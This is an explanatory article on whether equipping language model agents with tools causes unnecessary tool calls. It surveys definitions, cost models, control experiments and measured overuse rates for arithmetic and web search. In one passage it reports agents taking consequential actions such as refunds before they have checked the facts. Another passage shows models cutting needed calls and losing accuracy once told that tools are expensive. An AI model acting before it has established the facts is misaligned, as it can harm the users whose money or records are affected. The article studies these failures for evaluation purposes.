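# Does giving a language model agent a tool make it more likely to use it unnecessarily?

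## How a model comes to call a tool, and what the question asks

A language model agent consists of a language model and software that acts on the model's output, for example by running a web search, adding up a column of figures, editing a file or sending a payment. Each of these functions is a tool. Without tools, a model can only produce text, drawing on its training and what the user has typed. Developers add tools so that an agent can do more than this, but agents sometimes use them unnecessarily, for instance by searching the web for a date that the model would have given correctly anyway. It is hard to establish whether having the tool causes such calls, partly because the question has several meanings that need different experiments.

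### From a request to a call

The software around the model is called the harness. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) defines an agent as the model and the harness together. The model can request a tool call, but only the harness can carry it out. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* therefore notes that a test of an agent tests both.

A model is given only a written definition of a tool, not the program behind it. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* lists the definition's main parts: a name, a description of when and how to use the tool, and the parameters, which are the pieces of information a call must supply. A tool for looking up places might be named "place_lookup", with the description "Returns stored data about a named place, such as its current population" and one parameter, the place.

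So the wording of a tool's description matters a lot. Anthropic's *Define tools* ranks detailed description as by far the most important factor in how well tools work, and recommends at least three or four sentences per tool. In its example, a good description of a stock price tool says which exchanges the tool covers, what currency the price is in, what kind of question the tool is for, and that it returns nothing else about the company. The poor description is a single short sentence that doesn't say when to use the tool.

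The harness sends these definitions to the model with the user's request as part of the context, which is all the text the model processes before it generates anything. OpenAI's service inserts them into the system message, the block of instructions that precedes the conversation. Anthropic's puts them in a special system prompt with the words "a set of tools you can use to answer the user's question". Adding a tool therefore changes the model's context even if the model never calls the tool. Many tools now reach the harness through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard under which a server lists its tools by name, description and input schema for any compatible agent. The protocol's software kits had passed 400 million downloads a month by July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

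Suppose a user asks "What is the capital of Australia?" while the place lookup is available. *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) used this pairing as a test item. On the default setting, the model can either answer directly or call the lookup.

It can generate an answer, "Canberra". The output contains no call, so the harness passes the text to the user and stops.

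The model can instead generate a structured call containing the tool's name and the argument "Australia". Nothing happens outside the model until the harness reads the call, queries the database and gets back a record with, say, the country's population. The harness then sends the model the whole conversation again: the definitions, the question, the call and the result. The model generates either an answer or another call. If it answers "Canberra", the user sees the same word as they would have without the call, but producing it took a database query and two passes through the model instead of one. In this case, the record did not contain the capital. Paturi and colleagues wrote their questions so that the tool would not return the answers. The tool was meant for requests like the current population of Nagpur.

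The loop runs until the model produces output without a tool call or the loop reaches some limit. Some tools, such as web search, can run on the model provider's servers, where a single request can trigger several rounds of searching before the developer's application receives anything back.

### Why agents have tools, and what a call costs

According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, tools fit tasks that a model cannot do from text alone, such as sending an email, updating a record, fetching today's prices or reading a company's database. Tools also guarantee the format of output that another program has to read. The guide advises against them for summaries, translation and general knowledge, and for small tasks where the overhead can exceed the work.

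Some of that overhead is money. Anthropic's guide *Web search tool* lists a price of $10 per 1,000 searches, plus the charge for tokens, the fragments of words by which providers meter text. The guide's sample response, which includes one search for the birth date of the mathematician Claude Shannon, uses 6,039 input tokens and 931 output tokens. The search results then count as input again in every later turn of the conversation. Even a tool with no fee adds to the bill, because its results re-enter the context and lead to further turns. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) estimates that this effect accounts for 4–12% of the cost of a run on a benchmark where no tool charged a fee.

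A tool call makes the user wait for the tool to run and then for the model to run again. *Held While Waiting* (2026) reports median times of 4.23 seconds across 50 calls to Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.97 seconds across 30 calls to public web addresses that stood in for tools. By those figures, a quick lookup adds about five seconds, most of it from the model's second pass.

Other tools take far longer. Across the coding-agent sessions in *TraceLab* (2026), the average tool call lasted 16.8 seconds, but durations varied widely. In the Claude sessions, 70% of calls finished within a second, while the 4.9% that ran for more than a minute took up 92% of all tool time. An unnecessary file read adds almost no time, but an unnecessary call that starts a second agent can add minutes. In *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026), tool execution accounted for 13% to 48% of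 running time, depending on the harness and the set of tasks.

Tools also use up context, even if the model never calls them, because every turn includes all their definitions again. *Tool Attention Is All You Need* (2026) uses a rule of thumb of 200 to 500 tokens per tool. With 120 tools at 395 tokens each, the definitions add up to about 1.42 million tokens over a conversation of 30 turns. Providers can store repeated text and charge less for it, but the definitions still take up context. OpenAI suggests a soft limit of fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn.

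Unneeded calls can also have side effects, and the harm from these has no natural upper bound. An unneeded search wastes a cent, but an unneeded refund moves money that running the model again does not bring back. Partly for this reason, the Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a call.

Fewer calls are not always better, because an agent that skips a needed search can report yesterday's weather or give a confident but outdated answer about a company that has since changed hands. When Anthropic built tests for web search in Claude.ai, it included questions that should trigger a search, such as the weather, and questions that should not, such as who founded Apple. Anthropic says that testing only the first kind risks producing an agent that searches for almost everything. Getting the balance right took many rounds of changes to the prompts and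 the test.

### Four claims inside one question

Does giving an agent a tool make unnecessary use more likely? In one sense the answer is yes, and trivially so. A model with no search tool makes no searches, needed or otherwise, and once it has the tool the number can only go up. An experiment that found more calls with a tool than without would have found nothing worth knowing. Four other claims do have content:

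1. Models call available tools at a substantial rate on tasks that need no call.
2. They do so because they misjudge whether a task needs a call, or because their output ignores a judgement that they have in some form already made.
3. The presence of a tool changes a model's behaviour even when the model does not call it.
4. A larger or more powerful tool set makes unneeded action more likely.

Any of these could be true while another is false. A model might call the place lookup for every capital city and still name each capital correctly, which is wasteful but otherwise harmless. Another model might never call the lookup but give worse answers because it is available.

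To test the claim about frequency, researchers need a standard for when a task needs no call. The standard has to be specific to the model, since a sum that is too hard for a small model may be easy for a large one. Researchers therefore have the model attempt the tasks without tools. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* to check that their easy tasks were in fact easy. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, ran each task three ways: with no tool, with a compulsory call, and with the choice left to the model. The first two runs show what happens with and without a call, and so whether the model's choice in the third was a good one.

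The claim about causes matters most in practice, because different causes need different remedies. Sun and colleagues consider two explanations: models lack the information they need to decide whether to call a tool, or they have it and fail to act on it. If the information is missing, the model needs a better estimate of its own abilities, from training or from outside. If the model has the information, a developer might read it from the model's internal state and use it to steer the output. A more mundane explanation is that the system prompt asks for tool calls, and an experiment has to rule this out before it can support either of the other two. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* recommends wording such as "Always call a tool first before responding" to developers who want more calls, and a model that follows this instruction hasn't misjudged its need for the tool. Training can create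 a similar habit if it rewards correct answers without penalizing tool calls.

A tool set's size and power are separate variables, since a single command-line tool can do far more than fifty read-only lookups. Adding a delete function trivially makes unneeded deletions possible, because an agent without one can't delete anything. Better evidence would be a rise in total unneeded actions when the set grows and the task stays the same, or the choice of a stronger tool when a weaker one in the same set would have been enough. The natural comparison is therefore between a smaller set and a larger one, or between a weaker set and a stronger one.

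### The no-tool control

The claim about mere presence is unusual because the evidence for it doesn't appear in the log of calls. Suppose the user asks for the capital of Australia, the place lookup is available, and the agent replies that it can only provide data about places. Because the agent made no calls, it scores perfectly on any measure of overuse, even though it didn't answer the question.

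The model may have gone wrong because it lacks the fact, has trouble with this phrasing, or declines questions of this kind in general. The definition of the lookup tool in its context may also have altered the reply. The transcript fits all of these explanations equally well. Comparing the result with other questions doesn't help, because they may be easier or harder, and other models differ in too many ways at once. A no-tool control, which puts the same question to the same model with only the tool removed, can separate the explanations. If the model now answers "Canberra", it had the fact and could express it, and the tool was the only difference between the runs.

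A single pair of runs would be weak evidence, since a model's output varies from one run to the next. Paturi and colleagues used 500 questions across ten subjects. Each question had one checkable answer, could be answered from general knowledge, and was related to the tool's subject but outside its function. They recorded how often the model answered correctly and how often it called the tool, and the two rates have to be read together. Suppose, for illustration, that correct answers fall by 20 percentage points when the tool is available, and the model calls it in 5% of runs. Even if every call spoiled an answer, calls could account for at most 5 of the 20 points. The other 15 would have to come from runs in which the model didn't call the tool.

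The control request must omit the tool, because forbidding calls can leave text about it in the context. Both OpenAI and Anthropic offer a setting that forbids calls, and OpenAI describes its version as a way to "imitate" passing no functions. According to Anthropic, when this setting is used with Claude Opus 5.5, a request that supplies at least one tool still adds a tool-use system prompt of 286 tokens, while a request that supplies no tools adds none. A comparison that uses the setting as its control therefore measures the effect of permission to call, with much of the tool's text in the context on both sides. An instruction not to use any tools is a worse control, because it adds more text about tools.

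Even a proper removal takes away several things at once. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, therefore placed two conditions between no tool and a working tool. In one, the prompt adopts the format of tool calling but offers no tool. In the other, the model can make calls and gets back an empty placeholder result. The difference in accuracy between the two ends then splits into steps:

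$$\text{Acc}(\text{working tool}) - \text{Acc}(\text{no tool}) = \Delta_{\text{format}} + \Delta_{\text{protocol}} + \Delta_{\text{execution}}$$

Each term is the change from one condition to the next, so the terms add up exactly to the total change, but the size of each can depend on the order in which the parts are added. The placeholder condition also includes runs in which the model made calls, so the protocol term mixes the effect of being shown a tool with the effect of using it. Comparing the same question with and without the tool definition is a more direct test of the tool's presence alone, provided that the experimenter also counts the calls.

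## What makes a tool call unnecessary

A no-tool control shows how well a model does unaided, but researchers use several incompatible standards for how well it must do before a tool call counts as unnecessary. A calculator call for 2 + 2 would be unnecessary under all of them. The standards differ on rechecking a bank balance before a transfer, searching for a fact that may have changed, and running a check that the user would want on record.

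### Labels fixed in advance

The simplest method is for a person or a model to label each query in advance as needing a tool or not. The MetaTool benchmark (2023) contains 1,040 queries labeled this way. *Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger* (2025) notes that the model under test sees only the query when it decides, with no tool names or descriptions. A MetaTool prompt in *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (2025) lists four reasons why a query may need a tool: it involves real-time or external data, has specialized inputs or outputs, is a domain task beyond a language model's capabilities, or requires personalization.

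Labels of this kind are safe in extreme cases. Any model needs a tool to report today's weather, and no model needs one to paraphrase pasted text. Sun and colleagues ensured that their hardest factual questions require a tool by asking about invented entities and events, which cannot have appeared in any model's training data.

Between the extremes, what counts as "beyond a language model's capabilities" depends on the model. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four small open-weight models the same 4,000 arithmetic problems without a calculator. The problems ranged from sums like 21 + 59 to long chains of mixed operations. By their test of reliability, Qwen3-8B needed a calculator for 14.4% of the problems and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct needed one for 52.1%. No single set of labels marking which problems need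 a calculator can be right for both models, and labels written for one generation of models will go out of date with the next.

A model judge that reads the agent's whole transcript has more evidence. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) gives its judge a rubric that faults agents for using tools on tasks that require none and for ignoring tools that would solve the problem. But the judge still has to guess what the agent could have done without the tool, because the transcript doesn't include a run without it.

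### Judging a call by its result

In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) used a measurement instead of the label. They wanted to train GPT-J, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters, to insert tool calls into text. To build the training data, they had the model propose calls at many points in ordinary web text, ran the calls, and kept only those whose results made the next words easier to predict. One of their examples is the text "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test". The call, placed just before "29%", divides 400 by 1400, and reading the result, 0.29, makes a model much more likely to predict "29%".

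The filter uses the model's loss *L* on the words that follow, which is low when the model gave those words a high probability. A call survives if

$$\min\big(L_{\text{no call}},\; L_{\text{call without result}}\big) - L_{\text{call with result}} \;\ge\; \tau$$

The minimum is there because the written call might help even without a result, and only improvement due to the result counts. The loss also gives most weight to the next token and none beyond the fifth, so the result has to help almost immediately. With natural logarithms, a threshold τ of 1 requires the result to make those tokens about 2.7 times as probable on average. When Schick and colleagues raised τ from 0.5 to 1 to 2, with the same model and tool, the number of calculator examples they kept fell from 3,680 to 994 to 138.

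The filter correctly rejects a calculator call for 2 + 2, because the model already predicts "4" and the calculator can hardly improve on that. It does worse with facts that change. If a web page gives last year's population of a city and the search returns this year's, the result makes the page's figure harder to predict, so the filter discards a useful search. It also discards a balance check that confirms a figure the model already expected. The filter requires the text that comes next, so it can sort training examples, but a working agent can't use it to decide whether to call a tool.

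### Measuring against the model's own ability

Later definitions start from what the model can answer without tools. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, let α be the share of all questions that the model answers correctly unaided, and β the share of *those* on which it calls at least one tool when it has the chance. Their tool overuse rate is the product:

$$O = \alpha \cdot \beta$$

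*O* is therefore a share of all questions, including those the model can't answer, which makes it hard to compare across models. Suppose one model can answer 90% of a test unaided and calls a tool on 30% of those questions, while another can answer only 30% and calls a tool on 90% of those. Both have an overuse rate of 27%, but the second is three times as likely to call a tool when it doesn't need one, so β is the better measure of restraint.

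A single question can also lead to both necessary and unnecessary tool calls, and one label for the whole question can't distinguish them. Qian and colleagues give the example of someone asking about the newest chip from Tim Cook's company. The model knows that the company is Apple, so it doesn't need to search for that, but it does need to search for the newest chip. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) puts such tasks in a separate category, between those that strictly require tools and those that the model's knowledge covers.

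"Can answer unaided" also needs a standard of reliability. Cheng and colleagues run the model on each question *N* = 10 times without tools, at a temperature of 0.7, which lets the output vary between runs. They count a tool as unnecessary for that model on that question if all ten answers are right, and necessary otherwise. They reason that a model that is only sometimes right may still benefit from help.

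Other researchers use different criteria for when a question needs a tool. Sun and colleagues make the model attempt each task without tools and label the task by the result. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, run the model eight times and call a question simple if at least half the answers are right. The criteria differ greatly in strictness. If the runs are independent, a model with unaided accuracy *p* answers correctly in all ten runs with probability *p*¹⁰, which is only 74% at *p* = 0.97. The table gives the probability that a question is labeled as needing a tool under each criterion.

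| Unaided accuracy | Must be right in 1 of 1 | At least 4 of 8 | 10 of 10 | 15 of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | under 0.1% | 10% | 14% |
| 97% | 3% | under 0.1% | 26% | 37% |
| 90% | 10% | under 0.1% | 65% | 79% |
| 70% | 30% | 6% | 97% | over 99% |

If a model gets a question right 90% of the time, Zeng and colleagues would almost certainly classify the question as simple, while Cheng and colleagues would more likely than not classify it as needing a tool. A tool call on that question would then count as overuse in the first study and as good judgement in the second.

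Cheng and colleagues tested how much their choice of *N*, the number of runs, affected their results. Averaged over the four models, the share of arithmetic problems that needed a tool rose from 26.2% with five runs to 32.0% with ten and 34.7% with fifteen. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 factual questions, it rose from 22.5% to 28.2% to 31.4%. If an agent called the calculator on every arithmetic problem, 73.8% of its calls would count as unnecessary with five runs and 65.3% with fifteen, so an overuse figure is hard to interpret without knowing *N*.

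All these tests also ignore whether the tool helps. Wu and colleagues separate *need*, which depends on the model and the task, from *utility*, which is the change in the score when the model uses the tool. In one test, GPT-OSS-120B described 500 entities taken from real chat logs, and its unaided answers were inadequate for 350 of them. A compulsory web search improved only 44% of those 350 answers, so the model often needed help that the search didn't provide.

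### Redundant and irrelevant calls

Zeng and colleagues count a call as overuse if the model's own knowledge is enough to reach the right answer or if the call adds no information. They divide overuse into redundant and irrelevant calls. A call is redundant if the model could reliably do the task unaided, such as adding 2 and 2, or has already been given the information. A call is irrelevant if the tool cannot serve the request. Zeng and colleagues describe this as the model attributing abilities to the tool that it doesn't have, to make up for a gap in the model's reasoning.

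Testing whether a model can answer a question without tools doesn't detect irrelevant tool calls. Suppose a user asks for a company's current share price, and the agent has only a weather tool and calls it. The model can't know the price, so it fails all ten runs without tools. The question therefore counts as needing a tool, and the useless weather call counts as necessary. Cheng and colleagues avoid this problem by pairing arithmetic with a calculator and factual questions with a search tool, but an agent with fifty tools has many irrelevant ones it could call.

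The two kinds can overlap. For example, an agent might try to find the capital of Australia, which it can name without a tool, in a place lookup that holds no capitals. The distinction is still useful because an agent could avoid the first mistake by better judging what it can answer unaided, and the second by better judging what the tool can provide.

A fair test of whether a call "adds no information" has to use how likely the call was to add something when the agent made it, because nobody knows what a call will add until it returns. A balance check that shows the expected figure looks pointless in hindsight, but by that standard every check that found nothing wrong would be a waste.

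### When a call pays

Let *p* be the probability that the model gets the task right unaided, and *q* the probability that it does so with the tool. Let *V* be the value of a right answer compared with a wrong one, and *c* the cost of the call, including fees, delay and any side effects. Without the call, the expected value is *pV*. With it, the expected value is *qV* − *c*. The call pays if

$$(q - p)\,V > c$$

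Zeng and colleagues derive the same condition: a tool call must increase reliability by more than its extra cost, weighted by how much cost matters relative to a correct answer.

Suppose a model is right 97% of the time unaided and 99% of the time with a tool, and each call costs 5 cents. If a right answer is worth $1, the call adds 2 cents of expected value, for a net loss of 3 cents. If a right answer is worth $100, the call adds $2 of expected value for the same 5 cents, so it is well worth making. The break-even point is a right answer worth $2.50. The question, the model and the tool can be identical in both cases, so a definition based only on those three can't distinguish the wasteful call from the worthwhile one.

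The rule also explains why tests of unaided ability work well. As Wu and colleagues note, a tool can't improve on a perfect answer, so its utility can never exceed the model's need. Here, that means *q* − *p* is at most 1 − *p*. At 97% unaided accuracy, even a perfect tool adds only three percentage points, so if a correct answer is worth $1, no call that costs more than 3 cents is worth making. High unaided accuracy is a good reason to skip a call only when the stakes are modest. If a correct answer is worth $10,000, the same three points are worth up to $300.

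Each of the other definitions can be read as a rough version of this rule. Tests of unaided ability measure only *p*. In Toolformer, the drop in loss corresponds roughly to *q* − *p*, and the threshold τ to the ratio of cost to value. A call that adds no information leaves *q* equal to *p*, so it is unnecessary if it has any cost at all. A fixed label is a guess at the result of the full calculation for a typical model and a typical user.

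*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) uses a variant in which looking something up multiplies the reward by a discount factor γ instead of subtracting a fixed cost. The agent should retrieve if γ*q* is at least *p*. With the numbers above, retrieving is just worthwhile at a discount of 2% but not at 5%. *V* cancels out of this condition, so the decision is the same for a $1 question and a $100 question. That suits a delay that does more harm when more is at stake, but not a search fee, which stays at a cent however valuable the answer is.

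The rule is hard to apply because a working agent knows neither *p* nor *q*, but researchers can measure what would have happened after each action. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) took 1,036 decision points from a simulated tool environment and tried every permitted action at each one, whether acting, gathering more information or handing over to a human. They scored the 3,115 outcomes on task completion, interaction cost and irreversible errors. Irreversible errors affect *V*, the gap in value between a right answer and a wrong one. If a wrong transfer loses money permanently, that loss counts towards *V* and can make a check worthwhile even when success itself is worth little.

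### Repeated look-ups and prudent checks

For 2 + 2, both *p* and *q* are practically 1, so the call is unnecessary however high the stakes. For the bank balance, suppose an agent read it this morning and the user now asks it to transfer most of the money. The transfer depends on the current balance, which may have changed. If there is a 3% chance that a card payment has gone through since the agent last checked, spending a few cents to check again is cheap protection against a failed or overdrawn transfer.

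Now suppose the agent read the balance a second ago and nothing else can touch the account. Reading it again can't change the odds, so *q* equals *p* and the gain is zero. This is true whether the transfer is for $10 or $10 million, because higher stakes only multiply an improvement in accuracy, and here there is none. An agent that reads an unchanged balance four times in a row before a large payment may look cautious, but it is wasting calls. A call is verification rather than redundancy if it could turn up something that would change what the agent does next.

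Whether an agent needs to look up a plain fact also depends on when the user asks, so a label based only on a query's wording will be wrong for at least some of the times at which a user might send it. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) collected 1,864 conversations in which an agent had already looked something up and the user then asked a follow-up question. They made three versions of each, identical except for the time that had passed, and asked people whether the agent should call a tool again or answer directly. People clearly favoured one choice in only 3,016 of the 5,592 versions (54%).

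Running the model repeatedly without the tool doesn't solve this problem either, because getting the same answer each time is no evidence that the answer is still correct. A model that learned the name of a company's chief executive in training will give that name every time. If the company has since replaced that person but the answer key is as old as the training data, the answer will be marked correct and the search will be counted as unnecessary.

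A check made for the record is harder to fit into the rule, because it may not improve the answer. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) use the example of a customer who wants a refund for a duplicate charge. The agent can refund the right charge for the right amount and get a success message without checking whether the charge was a duplicate. Lin and colleagues count this as a failure because they require the agent to establish the facts about that specific charge before it acts. Reading $49.99 on one charge does not confirm the amount of another.

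One could say that the agent guessed well and a look-up would have been wasted. But a business that has to justify its refunds to an auditor wants the evidence as well as the outcome. The value of that evidence, call it *r*, belongs on the left of the inequality:

$$(q - p)\,V + r > c$$

If *r* is large enough, a call can be worth making even if it doesn't affect whether the agent is right. But *r* should count only where the user or the task requires the record, since otherwise anyone could defend any call by claiming that the record might be nice to have.

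*Before Agents Decide* (2026) distinguishes pragmatic actions, which advance the task, from epistemic actions, which improve the evidence for a decision, like turning a Rubik's Cube to see its hidden side. A look-up before a refund moves no money and changes no record, so it would count as waste if we measured only progress towards the goal.

Agents often skip such checks. Lin and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, GLM-5.2, Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, each in two harnesses, on tasks that called for a single consequential action. In 37.0% to 66.9% of the cases where agents tried to act, depending on the model and harness, they did so before the evidence was complete. These premature actions would not show up as faults in a count of unnecessary calls.

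### Counting the calls an agent should have made

An agent that never calls a tool has an overuse rate of zero on every definition above, so a measure of overuse alone would rank it first, however many needed calls it skipped. This is a practical risk because recent studies have mostly targeted overuse, according to *From Knowing to Acting*. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) takes a criterion from Wang and colleagues that covers both overuse and skipping needed calls. An agent should call a tool only when it can't resolve its uncertainty by reasoning alone, and it can fail by making an unnecessary query (over-delegation) or by answering directly without the evidence for its answer (tool bypass).

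The two errors are linked because crudely reducing one increases the other. Sun and colleagues told models that tools were expensive and should be used sparingly. Qwen3-4B-Instruct then made fewer calls on both easy and hard tasks. For each call per task that it cut, its accuracy fell by 17.3 percentage points on easy tasks and 42.4 points on hard ones. Counting only the avoided calls would have missed this loss of accuracy.

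Cheng, Fan and colleagues sort every question into one of four groups, according to whether the model needed the tool and whether it called it, which keeps overuse and underuse separate. If the two were added into a single error rate, a model that never called the tool would score well wherever few questions need it. Qwen3-8B needed the calculator for 14.4% of the arithmetic problems, so a version that never called it would have been right not to on the other 85.6%.

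The remedy is to score the two groups separately and average the results, as Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues do:

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{calls made where a call was right}}{\text{cases where a call was right}} + \frac{\text{direct answers where that was right}}{\text{cases where a direct answer was right}}\right)$$

An agent that never calls a tool gets 0% on the first part and 100% on the second, for a score of 50%. An agent that always calls one also gets 50%, as does an agent that tosses a coin to decide.

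## How often models call tools for what they can do unaided

Published rates of unnecessary tool calls range from zero to almost 100%. Some of that spread arises because studies define "unnecessary" differently, but much of it remains when researchers give different models the same questions, tools and instructions. The evidence is best for arithmetic and web search, where researchers can easily test a model without the tool. There is much less evidence for long tasks and deployed products.

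### Arithmetic with Python available

In an early measurement, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school math word problems. Each model attempted every problem once by reasoning alone and once with optional tools. The models called tools needlessly on more than 30% of problems, and Llama did so on more than 50%. These figures are the overuse rate *O*, which is a share of all problems, so Llama's rate on the problems it could solve unaided must have been at least as high. In some cases, a model solved a problem without tools but got it wrong when it had them.

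Qian and colleagues also tested XAgent and AgentGPT, two agent systems built on GPT models, on 50 GSM8K problems that needed no tool, and told them to use tools only when necessary. XAgent used its file system 35 times, Python 7 times and its user interface twice. AgentGPT used Python 16 times. Both were about ten times slower than GPT alone. Most of XAgent's extra work was unrelated to arithmetic because it kept saving results redundantly. AgentGPT called a code-writing tool after it had already produced the answer.

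In 2026 Zeng and colleagues ran a larger version of the test, with sixteen models and a Python interpreter. For each model, they sorted the 1,319 GSM8K test problems into easy ones, which the model got right in at least half of eight unaided runs, and hard ones. On easy problems, GLM-4.6 averaged 0.09 Python calls, GPT-5.2 0.10, and DeepSeek-V3.2 0.98. ReTool-32B, which was trained by reinforcement learning with Python, averaged 3.09. The overall average they report, 0.93 calls per easy problem, is a poor guide to individual models because their averages differ by a factor of more than thirty.

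On GSM8K, models called Python only slightly more often on problems they found hard than on those they found easy. The average rose from 0.53 to 0.58 calls per problem for the six frontier models and from 0.86 to 0.93 for the six ordinary open-weight ones. A few models showed a larger difference, such as Qwen3-8B, which went from 0.56 to 0.92. The difference was also larger on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students, where DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 3.12 calls on the problems it found easy and 5.50 on the others, and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.92 and 3.76. These two models therefore adjust to difficulty to some extent, but they call Python often even on problems they find easy.

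### Does Python make easy problems harder?

Zeng and colleagues also found that most models did worse on easy GSM8K problems when Python was available, and much better on hard ones. GPT-5.2 fell from 99.3% to 95.0% on easy problems, while Gemini 3 Pro rose from 12% to 63% on hard ones. This suggests that whether a tool helps or hurts depends on whether the model needs it.

The problem with this reading is that Zeng and colleagues describe only one set of eight unaided runs, which they used both to sort the problems and to calculate each group's baseline score. Suppose a model solves a certain problem half the time. There is a 64% chance that it succeeds in at least four of the eight runs, so that the problem counts as easy, and in those cases its average score is 61%. Otherwise the problem counts as hard, and the average score is 31%. In both cases, the expected score on another unaided attempt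 is 50%. Repeating the unaided test would therefore show a fall on easy problems and a gain on hard ones, with no tool involved.

Combining the two groups removes this effect because every problem then counts, whichever group it was in. Zeng and colleagues list the group sizes for fifteen of the models, which is enough to calculate each model's accuracy on the whole test. The last column of the table gives this accuracy for nine of them.

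| Model | Python calls per easy problem | Accuracy on easy problems, unaided → with Python | Accuracy on all problems, unaided → with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.09 | 95.2% → 90.2% | 89.2% → 87.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 99.3% → 95.0% | 95.3% → 91.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | 99.2% → 97.6% | 96.1% → 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.68 | 96.4% → 79.7% | 85.5% → 76.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.70 | 88.6% → 39.4% | 77.3% → 34.2% |
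| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.86 | 98.0% → 86.5% | 85.2% → 83.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.98 | 99.3% → 94.2% | 96.3% → 91.8% |
| SimpleTIR-7B | 1.20 | 89.9% → 96.9% | 82.0% → 92.0% |
| ReTool-32B | 3.09 | 98.1% → 91.8% | 94.9% → 88.8% |

Accuracy on the whole test fell for thirteen of the fifteen models. One exception is SimpleTIR-7B, whose training filtered out runs with empty turns. The other is Claude Haiku 4.5, which rose from 36% unaided to 70% with the tool. The 36% can't be right, because the same calculation gives it 39% unaided on AIME, and no model is better at competition mathematics than at grade-school word problems. Some fault in the test probably prevented most of its unaided answers from counting.

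Zeng and colleagues also sorted problems by the model's accuracy over 1,024 unaided runs, far too many for luck to move a problem from one end of the scale to the other. Performance with Python still dropped on problems that models solved more than 90% of the time unaided, so the drop on easy problems is mostly real, at least in this set-up.

The gain on hard problems is more doubtful. Gemini 3 Pro's hard group contained 196 problems, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B's contained 45. Gemini is unlikely to fail at grade-school arithmetic four times as often. Some of its runs probably failed for reasons unrelated to the problem, such as a lost or unreadable answer, and would have succeeded on a rerun with or without Python.

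The drop in accuracy on easy problems also doesn't show that tool calls caused it. GPT-5.2 made about one call per ten easy problems and lost 4.3 percentage points. For calls to explain the whole drop, more than two in five would have had to turn a right answer into a wrong one. On AIME, GPT-5.2 fell from 99.8% to 52.3% on its 50 easy problems when it had Python. I think a fault in the harness is a more likely cause of that drop than the Python interpreter.

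### Searching for answers that nobody has

Web search adds a difficulty that arithmetic lacks, because some questions have no answer to find. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, built a test of 1,188 questions, half unanswerable. The unanswerable ones ask about the future ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), rest on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or leave out necessary context ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state). The right response to these is to abstain, for instance by saying that nobody knows or asking what the user meant.

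Nine models took the test without search and again with up to ten searches of Wikipedia per question. With search, average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, while correct abstention on unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. (The nine models' individual abstention scores without search average 53.6%, so the fall is nearer six points than seven.)

Most of the fall comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which correctly abstained on 60.8% of unanswerable questions without search and 27.5% with it. The average for the other eight models fell from 52.7% to 50.2%, and Kimi-K2 improved slightly. A change of two or three points is also hard to trust because a language model marked the responses, and its marks matched a human's on 84% of a sample of 100 responses to unanswerable questions. The gain on answerable questions is much more reliable, since all nine models improved.

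To compare what a model spends with what it gets right, Xie and colleagues use tokens per correctness:

$$\text{TPC} = \frac{\sum_q \left(g_q + 0.25\,x_q + 500\,s_q\right)}{\text{number of correct responses}}$$

For each question *q*, *g* is the number of tokens the model generates, *x* is the number it reads, including search results, and *s* is the number of searches. A correct abstention counts as a correct response. If a model generates 200 tokens, reads 2,000 and searches once on every question, each question counts as 200 + 500 + 500 = 1,200 tokens. If half the responses are correct, the TPC is 2,400. Search doubled the average TPC across the nine models, from 382 to 765.

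TPC's weights are meant to reflect market prices, but the weight for searches is too low. At the prices Xie and colleagues cite, $0.60 per million output tokens and $5 per 1,000 searches, a search costs as much as about 8,300 output tokens, but TPC counts it as only 500. Longer reasoning also raises TPC even if the number of searches stays the same. So when o4-mini's TPC rose from 517 at low reasoning effort to 1,003 at medium and 1,492 at high, it wasn't necessarily searching more.

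Diminishing returns were clearest when the limit on o4-mini's searches was raised from 0 to 19. Overall accuracy, the average of answering and abstaining, rose from 57.4% with no search to 59.9% with a limit of one and 60.9% with three, then fell to 60.1% with nineteen. Correct abstention fell from 52.3% to 46.3% over the whole range. TPC rose from 722 with no search to 4,661 at a limit of three and 9,120 at nineteen, so it nearly doubled over the last sixteen permitted searches without improving overall accuracy. These TPC values are far above the 1,020 that o4-mini scored in the main comparison with a limit of ten, so the trend is more informative than the absolute values.

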